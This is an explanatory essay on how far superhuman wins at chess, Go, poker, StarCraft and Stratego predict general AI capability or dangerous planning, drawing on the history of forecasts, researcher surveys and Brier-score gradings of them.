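# How well superhuman game results have predicted general AI capability and dangerous planning

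## What could a win at a game tell us about anything else?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tested their programs on games since the 1950s. IBM engineer Alex Bernstein wrote the first complete chess program in 1957, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess machines. Forty years later an IBM computer beat the world chess champion, and programs have since beaten leading players at Go, poker and the board wargame Stratego. The famous wins also started arguments about machines in general. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, reports that audiences at AI researchers' lectures after the 2016 Go match wanted to know whether computers had finally become intelligent, and what that would mean for the human race.

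Six results stand out.

| Year | System | Game | What it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Chess | World champion Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Go | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 |
| 2017 | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon) | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Four top professionals, over 120,000 hands |
| 2019 | Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook) | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands |
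| 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | StarCraft II, a real-time video game | Nearly all ranked players on the public ladder |
| 2025 | Ataraxos (four US universities) | Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws |

All six are specialist game systems, which their makers built or trained for one game or a small family of games. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is usually trained on text first and attempts many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one.

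People often call such results "superhuman", which should mean reliably better than the best human players under stated match conditions. Not every result in the table clearly meets that standard. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by one point over six games, fifteen months after losing to him 4–2, which is weak evidence of reliability. AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft players but did not reliably beat the best players.

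The conditions of a match matter as much as the score. AlphaGo and Lee played even games with two hours each, under conditions that Hassabis (2016) described before the match in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the Go program KataGo two games to one. But in the deciding game Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Most people in the Go world had still expected him to lose. A reader who wasn't told about the head start could wrongly conclude that humans were again better than programs at Go.

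### Why games became the test

Games appeal to AI researchers for practical reasons. A game has complete rules and a result that anyone can count, so nobody can dispute afterwards whether the machine did the task. It also has strong human players with years of practice, so researchers don't have to invent a standard of comparison. Chess also has the Elo rating system, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected results. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%. Psychologists value chess for similar reasons. The 2025 paper *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes it as complex yet highly controlled, with ratings that measure a player's level objectively.

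Some games also resemble problems people care about outside games. Brown and Sandholm chose poker for Libratus because it involves hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. Their paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), points out that negotiation, business strategy and cybersecurity also involve hidden information.

Luck can decide individual poker hands, so measuring skill requires playing many of them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reported that Libratus finished a 20-day match $1,766,250 ahead in chips, a margin its developers said was too large to be luck. Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

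The Stratego match shows the care that a good test takes. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, spread 20 games over three weeks, paid Niemeijer extra for each win or draw, and told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so that he could look for weaknesses. If the 16 games that weren't draws had been coin tosses, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of them about once in 3,900 tries. Sokota and colleagues point out that the games were not independent, since Niemeijer kept changing his approach. The result is strong evidence that Ataraxos was better at Stratego, but no number of extra games would show how much that tells us about anything else.

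The tidiness that makes games good tests also makes it easy for programs to learn from them. A program can improve by self-play, playing against copies of itself, and it gets a correct verdict at the end of every game with very little computation. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator runs at more than 40 million frames a second on one processor. Nobody has a simulator like that for a hospital or a peace negotiation, and Sokota and colleagues limit their hopes to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

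### What chess skill goes with in people

One everyday reason to expect a win to generalise is that we can reasonably guess that a human chess master is good at some other things too. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players outscore non-players on tests of cognitive ability by about half a standard deviation. On a bell curve, that puts the average player above roughly 69% of non-players. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* summarises a meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues, which found that stronger players tend to do better than weaker ones on fluid intelligence (solving new problems), processing speed, memory and acquired knowledge.

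The correlation might arise because chess trains the mind, or because able people take up chess and do well at it. Experiments with schoolchildren can separate these explanations, and at first sight they favour training. Chess lessons raised scores on cognitive and school tests by 0.34 standard deviations on average. *Your move*, a paper on chess and mathematics scores, cites an earlier analysis by Sala and Gobet, which found the same average across 24 studies, as evidence that chess skills transfer to school subjects.

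Sala and Gobet came to read the evidence differently because of the control groups. In all but one of the chess studies, the comparison children had no substitute activity, so novelty or the expectation of improving could have produced the gain. The one study that gave them another activity found an effect of 0.10. A single study is weak evidence, but music lessons and working memory training, with dozens of comparisons each, show a similar drop when the comparison group has another activity, from 0.25 to 0.03 for music and from 0.18 to 0.05 for working memory. Sala and Gobet explain this by arguing that expertise is mostly specific to one field. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of meaningful groupings of pieces, which don't help with algebra.

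If that is right, chess mostly reveals ability that a person already had. Inferring that a superb chess player is clever then depends on facts about people, so the inference doesn't carry over to machines. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a human master needed general intelligence to acquire the skill, whereas engineers can put it into a program directly. The studies of children remove the most natural reason to assume that machines will transfer what they learn, though they don't prove that machines can't, since machines learn differently.

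### Four conclusions that a win might support

People discussing game wins tend to conflate several claims that can be true or false independently. The boldest is that the winning system has general capability, meaning it can do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. If this were true of AlphaGo, it would do well at tasks other than Go. DeepMind made no such claim. In a post on Google's blog after the match, it described machines with the full intellectual range of a human as still a long way off.

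The same post called AlphaGo's learning methods "general purpose". That is a claim that the methods will work on other problems once somebody uses them to build a new system. Brown and Sandholm similarly described Libratus's techniques as not specific to poker, and IBM credits Deep Blue's architecture with uses in financial modelling and drug development.

Even from one game to another, methods have a mixed record of transferring. DeepMind (2022) reported that neither the methods behind AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, nor those that worked in poker carried over easily to Stratego, where a game can last hundreds of moves. Within three years, Sokota and colleagues found a form of self-play and search that worked in Stratego. They used the same techniques to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the best existing programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. A finding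 that a method does not transfer can therefore become outdated quickly, although all of this evidence comes from games.

One might also conclude from a win that AI as a whole is advancing fast, mainly because the win came sooner than expected. Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than many had predicted. An early win is some reason to think that other advances will come early too, but forecasters may have misjudged only Go. The cost of a win helps to distinguish these explanations. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, after industrial efforts costing millions had failed to beat the best humans. A win on that budget is better evidence that tools are improving than a win from one rich company's enormous project.

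Finally, a win may show that machine ability does not stop at the human level. This is the easiest of the four to establish, at least for the game in question, because one clear case disproves a universal ceiling. The two-stone handicap that Shin received in 2026 gives a rough idea of how far a Go program had surpassed the best human. Self-play suggests how this can happen. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that Pluribus started from random play and used no human games. It therefore had no human standard to imitate and then level off at. It is much less clear whether machines surpass people as readily in work that can't be scored by fixed rules.

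### How far a win should move a belief

A piece of arithmetic from probability theory keeps these claims apart. Take any of them, and ask how likely the win would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(win, if the claim is true) ÷ P(win, if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds on the claim:

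odds after the win = odds before the win × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using made-up figures, that someone gives a claim a 10% chance before the match, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a win is 60% likely when the claim is true and 50% likely when it is false, the ratio of those chances is 1.2. A win multiplies the odds by that ratio, giving 1.2 to 9, or a probability of about 12%. Even a widely reported win can therefore change the belief very little. If the chances were instead 50% and 10%, the ratio would be 5 and the odds would become 5 to 9. The probability would then rise to about 36%, which is a large change, though the claim would still be more likely false than true.

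Most of the disagreement about game wins is about the ratio's denominator, the probability of a win if the claim is false. Someone who thinks only a broadly intelligent machine could play championship chess will give a low probability to a win without broad intelligence, and so will get a high ratio. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Once people knew that this was enough to win, they could explain the win without broad intelligence, and the ratio for the claim that the machine was broadly intelligent fell towards 1. The same win could still be strong evidence that machines can pass the human level at chess, so each conclusion needs its own ratio.

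Two independent wins, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 25, which would raise the belief from 10% to about 74%. But if the second system used much the same method as the first, on a similar game, people who had seen the first win should have thought the second about as likely whether or not the wider claim was true, so the second win's ratio is close to 1. Losses should lower the belief. If the machine has a 50% chance of winning when the claim is true and a 10% chance when it is false, a loss should lower the belief from 10% to about 6%.

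### Planning, and planning that could do harm

Some people have taken game wins as a sign of danger, an interpretation that depends on what "planning" means. Planning is choosing actions by working out what they will lead to, and several of the systems in the table clearly do this. Ataraxos, for example, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates how candidate moves would play out under each guess, and shifts towards the moves that turn out best.

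Strategic awareness is an AI system's working model of the real world, including people, institutions and the system's own position in it. Risk-relevant planning is real-world planning that draws on this model and could cause serious harm if the system's aims were bad.

A Stratego program can plan well without strategic awareness, because it only has to model the board and the pieces. A program without that awareness would have been about as likely to beat Niemeijer as one with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the win is almost no evidence of strategic awareness.

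## How well did experts predict when machines would win?

Experts have been wrong about game wins in both directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. He and Allen Newell published the forecast in 1958. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, erred the other way. Around 1980, somebody at a computer chess championship asked the participants when a machine would beat the world champion. By Thompson's account, everyone else was far too optimistic. His own answer was 2011, but Deep Blue won in 1997.

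### Forecasts for Go

Forecasts for Go varied even more. The table compares some of them with the date of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, March 2016.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go fan | Perhaps a hundred years, or longer | At least 81 years too late |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | About ten years | 1 year too late |
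| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Four years, from a trend line | 1 year too early |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | Maybe ten years | 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | About a decade, from a trend | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, poker AI researcher | Five years at most | Correct |

Hut gave his forecast to The New York Times, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He based it on the claim that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game. That was a fairly accurate description of the programs of 1997, but it didn't show how fast they would improve.

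Hsu and Coulom each predicted that it would take about ten years, but they made their predictions seven years apart. Hsu was almost exactly right. Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs of his day, was off by eight years, though he had said that he didn't like making predictions. "Ten years" may have been more a way of calling the problem hard but solvable than a calculation. If so, the accuracy of each prediction depended mostly on when it was made.

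Yamashita and Bostrom had better evidence, because Go programs played on public servers that ranked them. The program Zen was ranked 1-dan on one such server in 2009, 3-dan in 2010 and 5-dan by early 2012, according to *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing-list post. (Strong players hold dan ranks, and a higher number is better.) The post also describes a $1,000 bet on whether a program could beat an amateur named Tromp. He won the 2010 match four games to none, but lost to Zen three games to one in January 2012.

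Predictions based on extending the trend in such data depended on the slope and on the estimated gap between programs and the best humans. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed that programs would keep gaining about one dan a year and estimated that they would beat the best humans in a decade. But a 5-dan program was fewer than five handicap stones weaker than the best player in the world, because professionals are much closer together in strength than amateurs are. At a gain of one stone a year from 2012, programs would close that gap by 2017.

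In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the AI policy researcher Brundage used Yamashita's forecast to argue that people should trust extrapolations over experts' gut feelings. Research on technology forecasting in which models beat intuition also supports this view. But the Go forecasts are weaker support than they first appear. One trend line missed by a year and another by eight, and the two ten-year guesses missed by the same margins. Brundage also concedes that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have moved his date later if he had redone the calculation in 2015.

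Bowling's answer also needs some caution. Brundage asked him at a conference in 2015 but published the answer in March 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, and people tend to remember forecasts that came true. Brundage also criticizes claims that experts were pessimistic and thought Go was a decade away, because those claims too rest on a few chosen remarks.

A fairer test is to extrapolate a trend publicly before the result is known. In spring 2016 Brundage did this for a standard set of several dozen Atari video games, and expected the best program's median score to be about 190–250% of a human's by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers later that year reported scores near the bottom and top of that range. He also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, which AlphaStar did that December. The Atari forecast was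 a success for extrapolation, though over only eight months.

The most embarrassing Go forecast was probably a show of hands in June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Thirty-three winners of the association's Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, were due to attend. A moderator asked the audience how long computers would need to master Go, starting at ninety years and counting down in tens. Only one man predicted less than ten years, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat its first professional a little over three years later.

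The wording makes this poor evidence of what computer scientists believed. The moderator probably meant "within ninety years", but some people seem to have heard "about ninety years". Someone who expected a win in eight years might have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten". Many people never raised a hand. Thompson had also just told the room how over-optimistic everyone had been about chess, which would have discouraged anyone from naming an early date. The audience was still too pessimistic, but we can't tell from the video by how much.

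### The weeks before the Lee Sedol match

Forecasting websites offer a cleaner record because they store each probability with its date. In December 2015, the site Metaculus asked whether an AI player would beat a professionally ranked human at Go in 2016. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post, reports that forecasters put the probability at 30% until late January. It rose to 90% after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) also shows a final forecast of 90%, from 131 people.

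The question covered only 2016, so someone who expected the win in 2018 would also have given a low probability. The 30% shows that the crowd did not expect an immediate win, but they may still have expected one within a few years.

AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui left the outcome against Lee Sedol, a much stronger player, uncertain. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected predictions in January 2016. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work that solved draughts, said he would bet on the human because AlphaGo lacked experience. He added that a program might beat the top players within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Toby Manning of the British Go Association said Go players had felt that programs were another ten years away from professional strength.

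On 8 March 2016, the day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. AlphaGo had been the favourite on Good Judgment Open since 9 February. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) lists a final forecast of 98%, but this is useless as a prediction because the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won the first two games. A later recollection that "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, gave AlphaGo only 20% doesn't fit the pre-match figures, though neither crowd was made up only of superforecasters.

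Once they had seen AlphaGo beat a professional, forecasting crowds correctly favored it, though without much confidence. They may then have become too confident in it. After Lee lost the first two games, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance, and he won one, though a single result can't show that 25% was wrong.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

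Two months after the match, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of experts about many tasks for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation didn't mention the topic, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to take part. Respondents and non-respondents differed little in seniority, citations or country.

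The survey covered 32 milestones, and each respondent was asked about four chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Researchers estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

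The table shows the median answers, in years from 2016, from the half who gave years.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 2 | 5 | 10 | Unmet in 2023 |
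| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | Met by December 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | Met by December 2026 |

Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined both halves of the survey. Researchers expected machines to win at most games within a few years, but expected serious mathematics to take decades. They gave machines a 50% chance of succeeding at poker within 3.6 years, StarCraft within 6 and Angry Birds within 3, compared with 33.8 years for the Putnam and 43.4 for publishable theorems.

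The poker forecast was the most accurate. In early 2016, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* named a World Series of Poker bracelet as the prize computers would struggle to win. The researchers predicted it would take three years, and three years later Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker.

### Scoring the forecasts

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 milestones. He judged that ten had happened and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He then measured the forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

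Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Levermore used the probability the researchers had given for 5.5 years after the survey, which left labs a further year to do the task. Where that date fell between two of the survey's percentages, he used the lower one. The researchers gave poker 90% and it was done, so it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. They gave StarCraft 50% and it wasn't done, so it scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. They gave transcribing speech as well as a typical human 10% and it was done, so it scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The average for these three is 0.36.

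The researchers scored 0.21 over all 32 milestones. Levermore calculated that they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that they had judged the overall pace about right.

The experts were less good at judging which tasks would come first. About 70% of the total penalty comes from six milestones that happened after being given only a 10% chance of happening by then. These include writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. When Levermore shuffled the experts' dates among the milestones once, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of the order. The average over all possible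 shuffles is about 0.27, so his single shuffle overstates the difference.

The grading is also open to dispute. Levermore first counted the StarCraft milestone as met and the milestone for explaining a program's game moves as unmet. He reversed both after readers objected, which changed the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also counted high-school history essays as unmet, although ChatGPT was already writing essays. Changing that verdict would have raised the score to 0.24, only slightly better than the score for answering 50% every time.

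A deeper objection is that Levermore counted a milestone as feasible only if somebody had publicly achieved it, but the survey asked what a lab could do if it tried. An unmet milestone may have been feasible but of no interest to any lab. The stricter test probably makes the researchers' forecasts look less accurate than they were, particularly on games. Levermore thought it close to an even chance that the top labs would have achieved two of four unmet milestones (Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly, folding laundry, and learning Go with a human amount of practice) if they had spent the previous year trying.

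He also scored only the half of respondents who gave years, and the other half, who gave probabilities, were often more cautious. For poker, the first group put the chance of machines winning at 90% within 5.5 years, while the second put it at 70% within ten years. Such gaps suggest that many respondents made up their answers on the spot, and that small changes in wording could change those answers.

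### The panel that put poker in the future

The same team ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept every task from 2016, including any that AI had already done.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the first two surveys. By his grading, the 2016 researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, which impressed him. The 2022 panel's median date for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027, eight years after Pluribus. The panel also expected AI to sort images into unfamiliar classes and write simple Python programs in 2025, though AI had already done both in 2021.

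Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task already done, and so imagined a harder version. Pluribus played six-player poker, whereas a World Series tournament has larger tables and many entrants, so a careful researcher could have thought the poker milestone had not yet been reached.

Alexander answered this objection with milestones that had not been met when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out three months later and, according to the judges he relied on, met five of them. The panel's median forecasts for those five were four, five, five, nine and ten years. Since "feasible" meant achievable within a year, the right answer to all five was zero. These forecasts are better evidence against the 2022 panel than the poker answer, because nobody could have taken these for trick questions.

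Alexander's comparison of early and late events is less convincing. He reports that nine events came earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none came later, but none could have been late by June 2023 because the panel's earliest expected date was 2024. His stronger evidence is that the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Even if all 32 milestones had each had a 10% chance, only about three should have arrived by then.

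Alexander suggests that similar researchers looked so good in 2016 and so bad in 2022 because many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right, whatever the current date. He found that the typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would not have moved if people had been forecasting a fixed date, and it would have moved by six years if they had only been repeating "about six years away". Grace and colleagues report that the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because its usual answer for a moderately hard task happened to fall just when language models became good.

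Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 panel expected machines to master tasks and the actual order. The task the panel expected machines to master first was again Angry Birds.

Forecasters may also expect too much progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 259 AI questions on that site and found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Moving every date earlier to correct for past errors could easily make forecasts worse.

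### Mathematics before Angry Birds

The mathematics forecasts looked right when Levermore and Alexander graded them in 2023. AI had met neither milestone, so the surveyed researchers got credit for low probabilities. In the third survey, that October, respondents still forecast that publishable theorems were 22 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecast of 27 years for solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

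It took about three years. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, also made with AI. Proving theorems was the part people had expected to take decades, though the survey's theorem milestone also required the system to come up with the theorems, which a list of supplied problems doesn't test.

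The researchers who gave probabilities in 2016 gave each of the two mathematics milestones a 5% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so a lab that could publish hundreds of results in October 2026 already met that definition in June. Each forecast therefore has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible.

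Eight of the original 32 milestones involved games, and Levermore and Alexander agreed in 2023 that AI had met only two of them, poker and explaining a program's moves. The other six were Angry Birds, StarCraft from video, Go with only as much practice as a human gets, and three about learning Atari or other computer games. The verdict on one of those three, beating professional testers on all Atari games, is debatable, because in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the usual human scores on all 57 games in the standard set. A lab could also have met some of the others since 2023 without attracting much notice.

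The reversal is partly due to what labs chose to work on. Proving theorems brings prestige and may help science, while few people would pay for the world's best Angry Birds player. The forecasts were about when a task would be feasible, whether or not any lab attempted it, so the researchers may have been right that a determined lab could have beaten Angry Birds by 2020. This can't explain the error on mathematics, because AI did the task decades before the median date. The evidence that researchers put mathematics much too late is therefore far stronger than the evidence that they put games too early.

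The unmet game milestones are also harder than their names suggest. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee when the survey went out, but the Go milestone required a win by a program that had played about 50,000 games, as Lee had, instead of the hundred million or so that AlphaGo had played against itself. Two of the others allowed a program only ten or twenty minutes with a game before it had to match or beat a novice. These milestones test learning from little experience, and a program can become superhuman without passing any of them.

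Treating games as the nearer step assumes that machines master tasks in a fixed order, with games early on and research mathematics near the end. Someone who believed this in 2023 could have taken the unbeaten Angry Birds levels as a sign that publishable theorems were a long way off, and would have been wrong within about three years. A win at Angry Birds in 2023 would have been just as poor a guide to when the theorems would come.

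## What was chess expected to show, and what did it show?

Newell and Simon predicted that computers would win at chess within ten years. In a 1958 paper with Cliff Shaw, they wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. No player can examine every line of play, so a good one has to know which few moves deserve attention. Simon thought this selectivity was central to thinking in general. He still described human thought as recognition plus selective search in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 New York Times story carried by The Spokesman-Review.

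The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Davis recalled thinking this far-fetched even in 1979, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

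Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim was mostly about what people would learn by building the machine, whereas Hofstadter's was about the machine itself. Both depend on how a winning program chooses its moves.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Plaat traces Deep Blue's basic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Such a program uses tree search to explore possible sequences of moves and replies, and an evaluation function to score how good the position at the end of each sequence is. It then works backwards from these scores by a rule called minimax, on the assumption that it will choose the move leading to the highest score and its opponent will choose the reply leading to the lowest.

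Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the program |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | +3 |
| A | Second | +5 |
| B | First | +1 |
| B | Second | Not needed |

The opponent would answer A with the first reply, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B leads to +1, so the opponent can hold B to +1 or less, whatever the second reply leads to. A must be better, so the program can skip the last position. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never lowers the value of the move the program chooses.

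The saving is much larger in a real game. With about 40 moves available in each position, a program looking four moves ahead (two by each side) has to evaluate 40⁴, or 2,560,000, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this to 3,199 if the program always examines the best move first. Real programs have to estimate the best order, so they save less.

Most of the chess knowledge is in the evaluation function. A simple one might give a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and subtract one side's total from the other's. Deep Blue also assigned values to many patterns in the arrangement of pieces. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that the team added patterns and roughly doubled the machine's speed between the 1996 and 1997 matches. Grandmasters played against it to expose weaknesses and helped choose its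 opening moves. Machine learning was too primitive to help much, so most of the knowledge came from people.

The rest was speed. Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom ones, according to ChessBase's *After Deep Blue IBM's Watson defeats Jeopardy champs*. Campbell said the 1997 machine examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead, with some lines reaching 20 pairs or more. At the top speed, it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives an estimate of about two positions a second for a human, which comes to 360 in the same time.

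Almost none of this was useful outside chess. Minimax would work in other two-player games where both sides see everything, but someone would have to supply the rules and a new evaluation function. Deep Blue's engineers had also built part of its chess program directly into the chips. For most problems outside games, nobody can list all the possible moves or score the positions they lead to.

Deep Blue couldn't answer simple questions about chess. Davis's examples include what checkmate is and whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. In *AI as Sport*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1997) imagined stretching the board to 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as before, because they divide a position into parts and think about each part separately. Programs like Deep Blue considered only the whole position and would be unable to search deeply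 on the longer board.

Hofstadter's prediction was wrong. The machine that beat the world champion had no general capability, and its builders had not tried to give it any.

### What people concluded

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Kasparov lost the rematch. He was persuaded by a decade of progress and by Deep Blue's win in the first game of the February 1996 match, which Kasparov went on to win. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told The New York Times, adding that he now realised it didn't. He compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he also complains that people learn nothing about how humans play chess from Deep Blue's success.

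Simon conceded in the 1996 story that he had not foreseen brute force bringing computers level with people. He still said Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognise useless lines and discard them. That seems a generous description of alpha-beta pruning, which only has to compare two numbers. McCarthy notes that Deep Blue also did some riskier pruning deep in the tree, which is closer to what Simon had in mind. But Deep Blue was still far less selective than a player who considers two positions a second.

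Kasparov and his computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, thought they saw the beginnings of intelligence in Deep Blue's play. Friedel said tactics were somehow turning into strategy. A 1997 commentary in the Washington Examiner expressed alarm that Deep Blue had played in a way machines were not supposed to. A deep enough search can produce moves that look strategic, so these impressions are weak evidence about what was going on inside the machine.

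The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, took a position between Hofstadter's and Simon's. He admitted that a year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, because it was so narrow that it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular complaint that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into unintelligent steps, and that a single neuron in Kasparov's brain doesn't understand chess either. He concluded that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent.

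I find no gap in McDermott's argument about blind search.

 It establishes that a machine working by brute force could be intelligent, but not that winning at chess requires intelligence.

The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. McCarthy complained that computer chess research had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Early programs had picked out promising moves and rejected moves that resembled known bad ones, as people do. Programmers dropped both methods because programs that relied on raw computing power won more games. If McCarthy was right, the hope of Newell, Shaw and Simon failed partly because researchers stopped using chess to study thinking.

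### What came of the win

IBM promised that Deep Blue's technology would be useful well beyond chess. Down To Earth's *Deeper Blue's next move* (1997) reported that it would cut the average time needed to develop a drug from 12 years to about six, but new drugs still commonly take a decade or more. In 1999 IBM opened a $29 million Deep Computing Institute, named after Deep Blue. *Deep Blue Goes Far and Wide* (1999), a Reuters story, reported that IBM committed more than 120 scientists and technologists to the institute, whose first projects included airline scheduling and weather modelling.

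Scientists did use IBM's computers, but this is almost no evidence that Deep Blue's chess methods work on other problems. The general-purpose computer inside Deep Blue was not developed to beat Kasparov, and similar ones were working at more than 2,800 sites, according to IndustryWeek's *Thomas J. Watson Research Center*. *Deep Blue to battle cancer* (Arellano, 2006) describes Toronto researchers using a related IBM supercomputer to analyse protein interactions. IBM would probably have sold such machines to scientists even if Deep Blue had lost.

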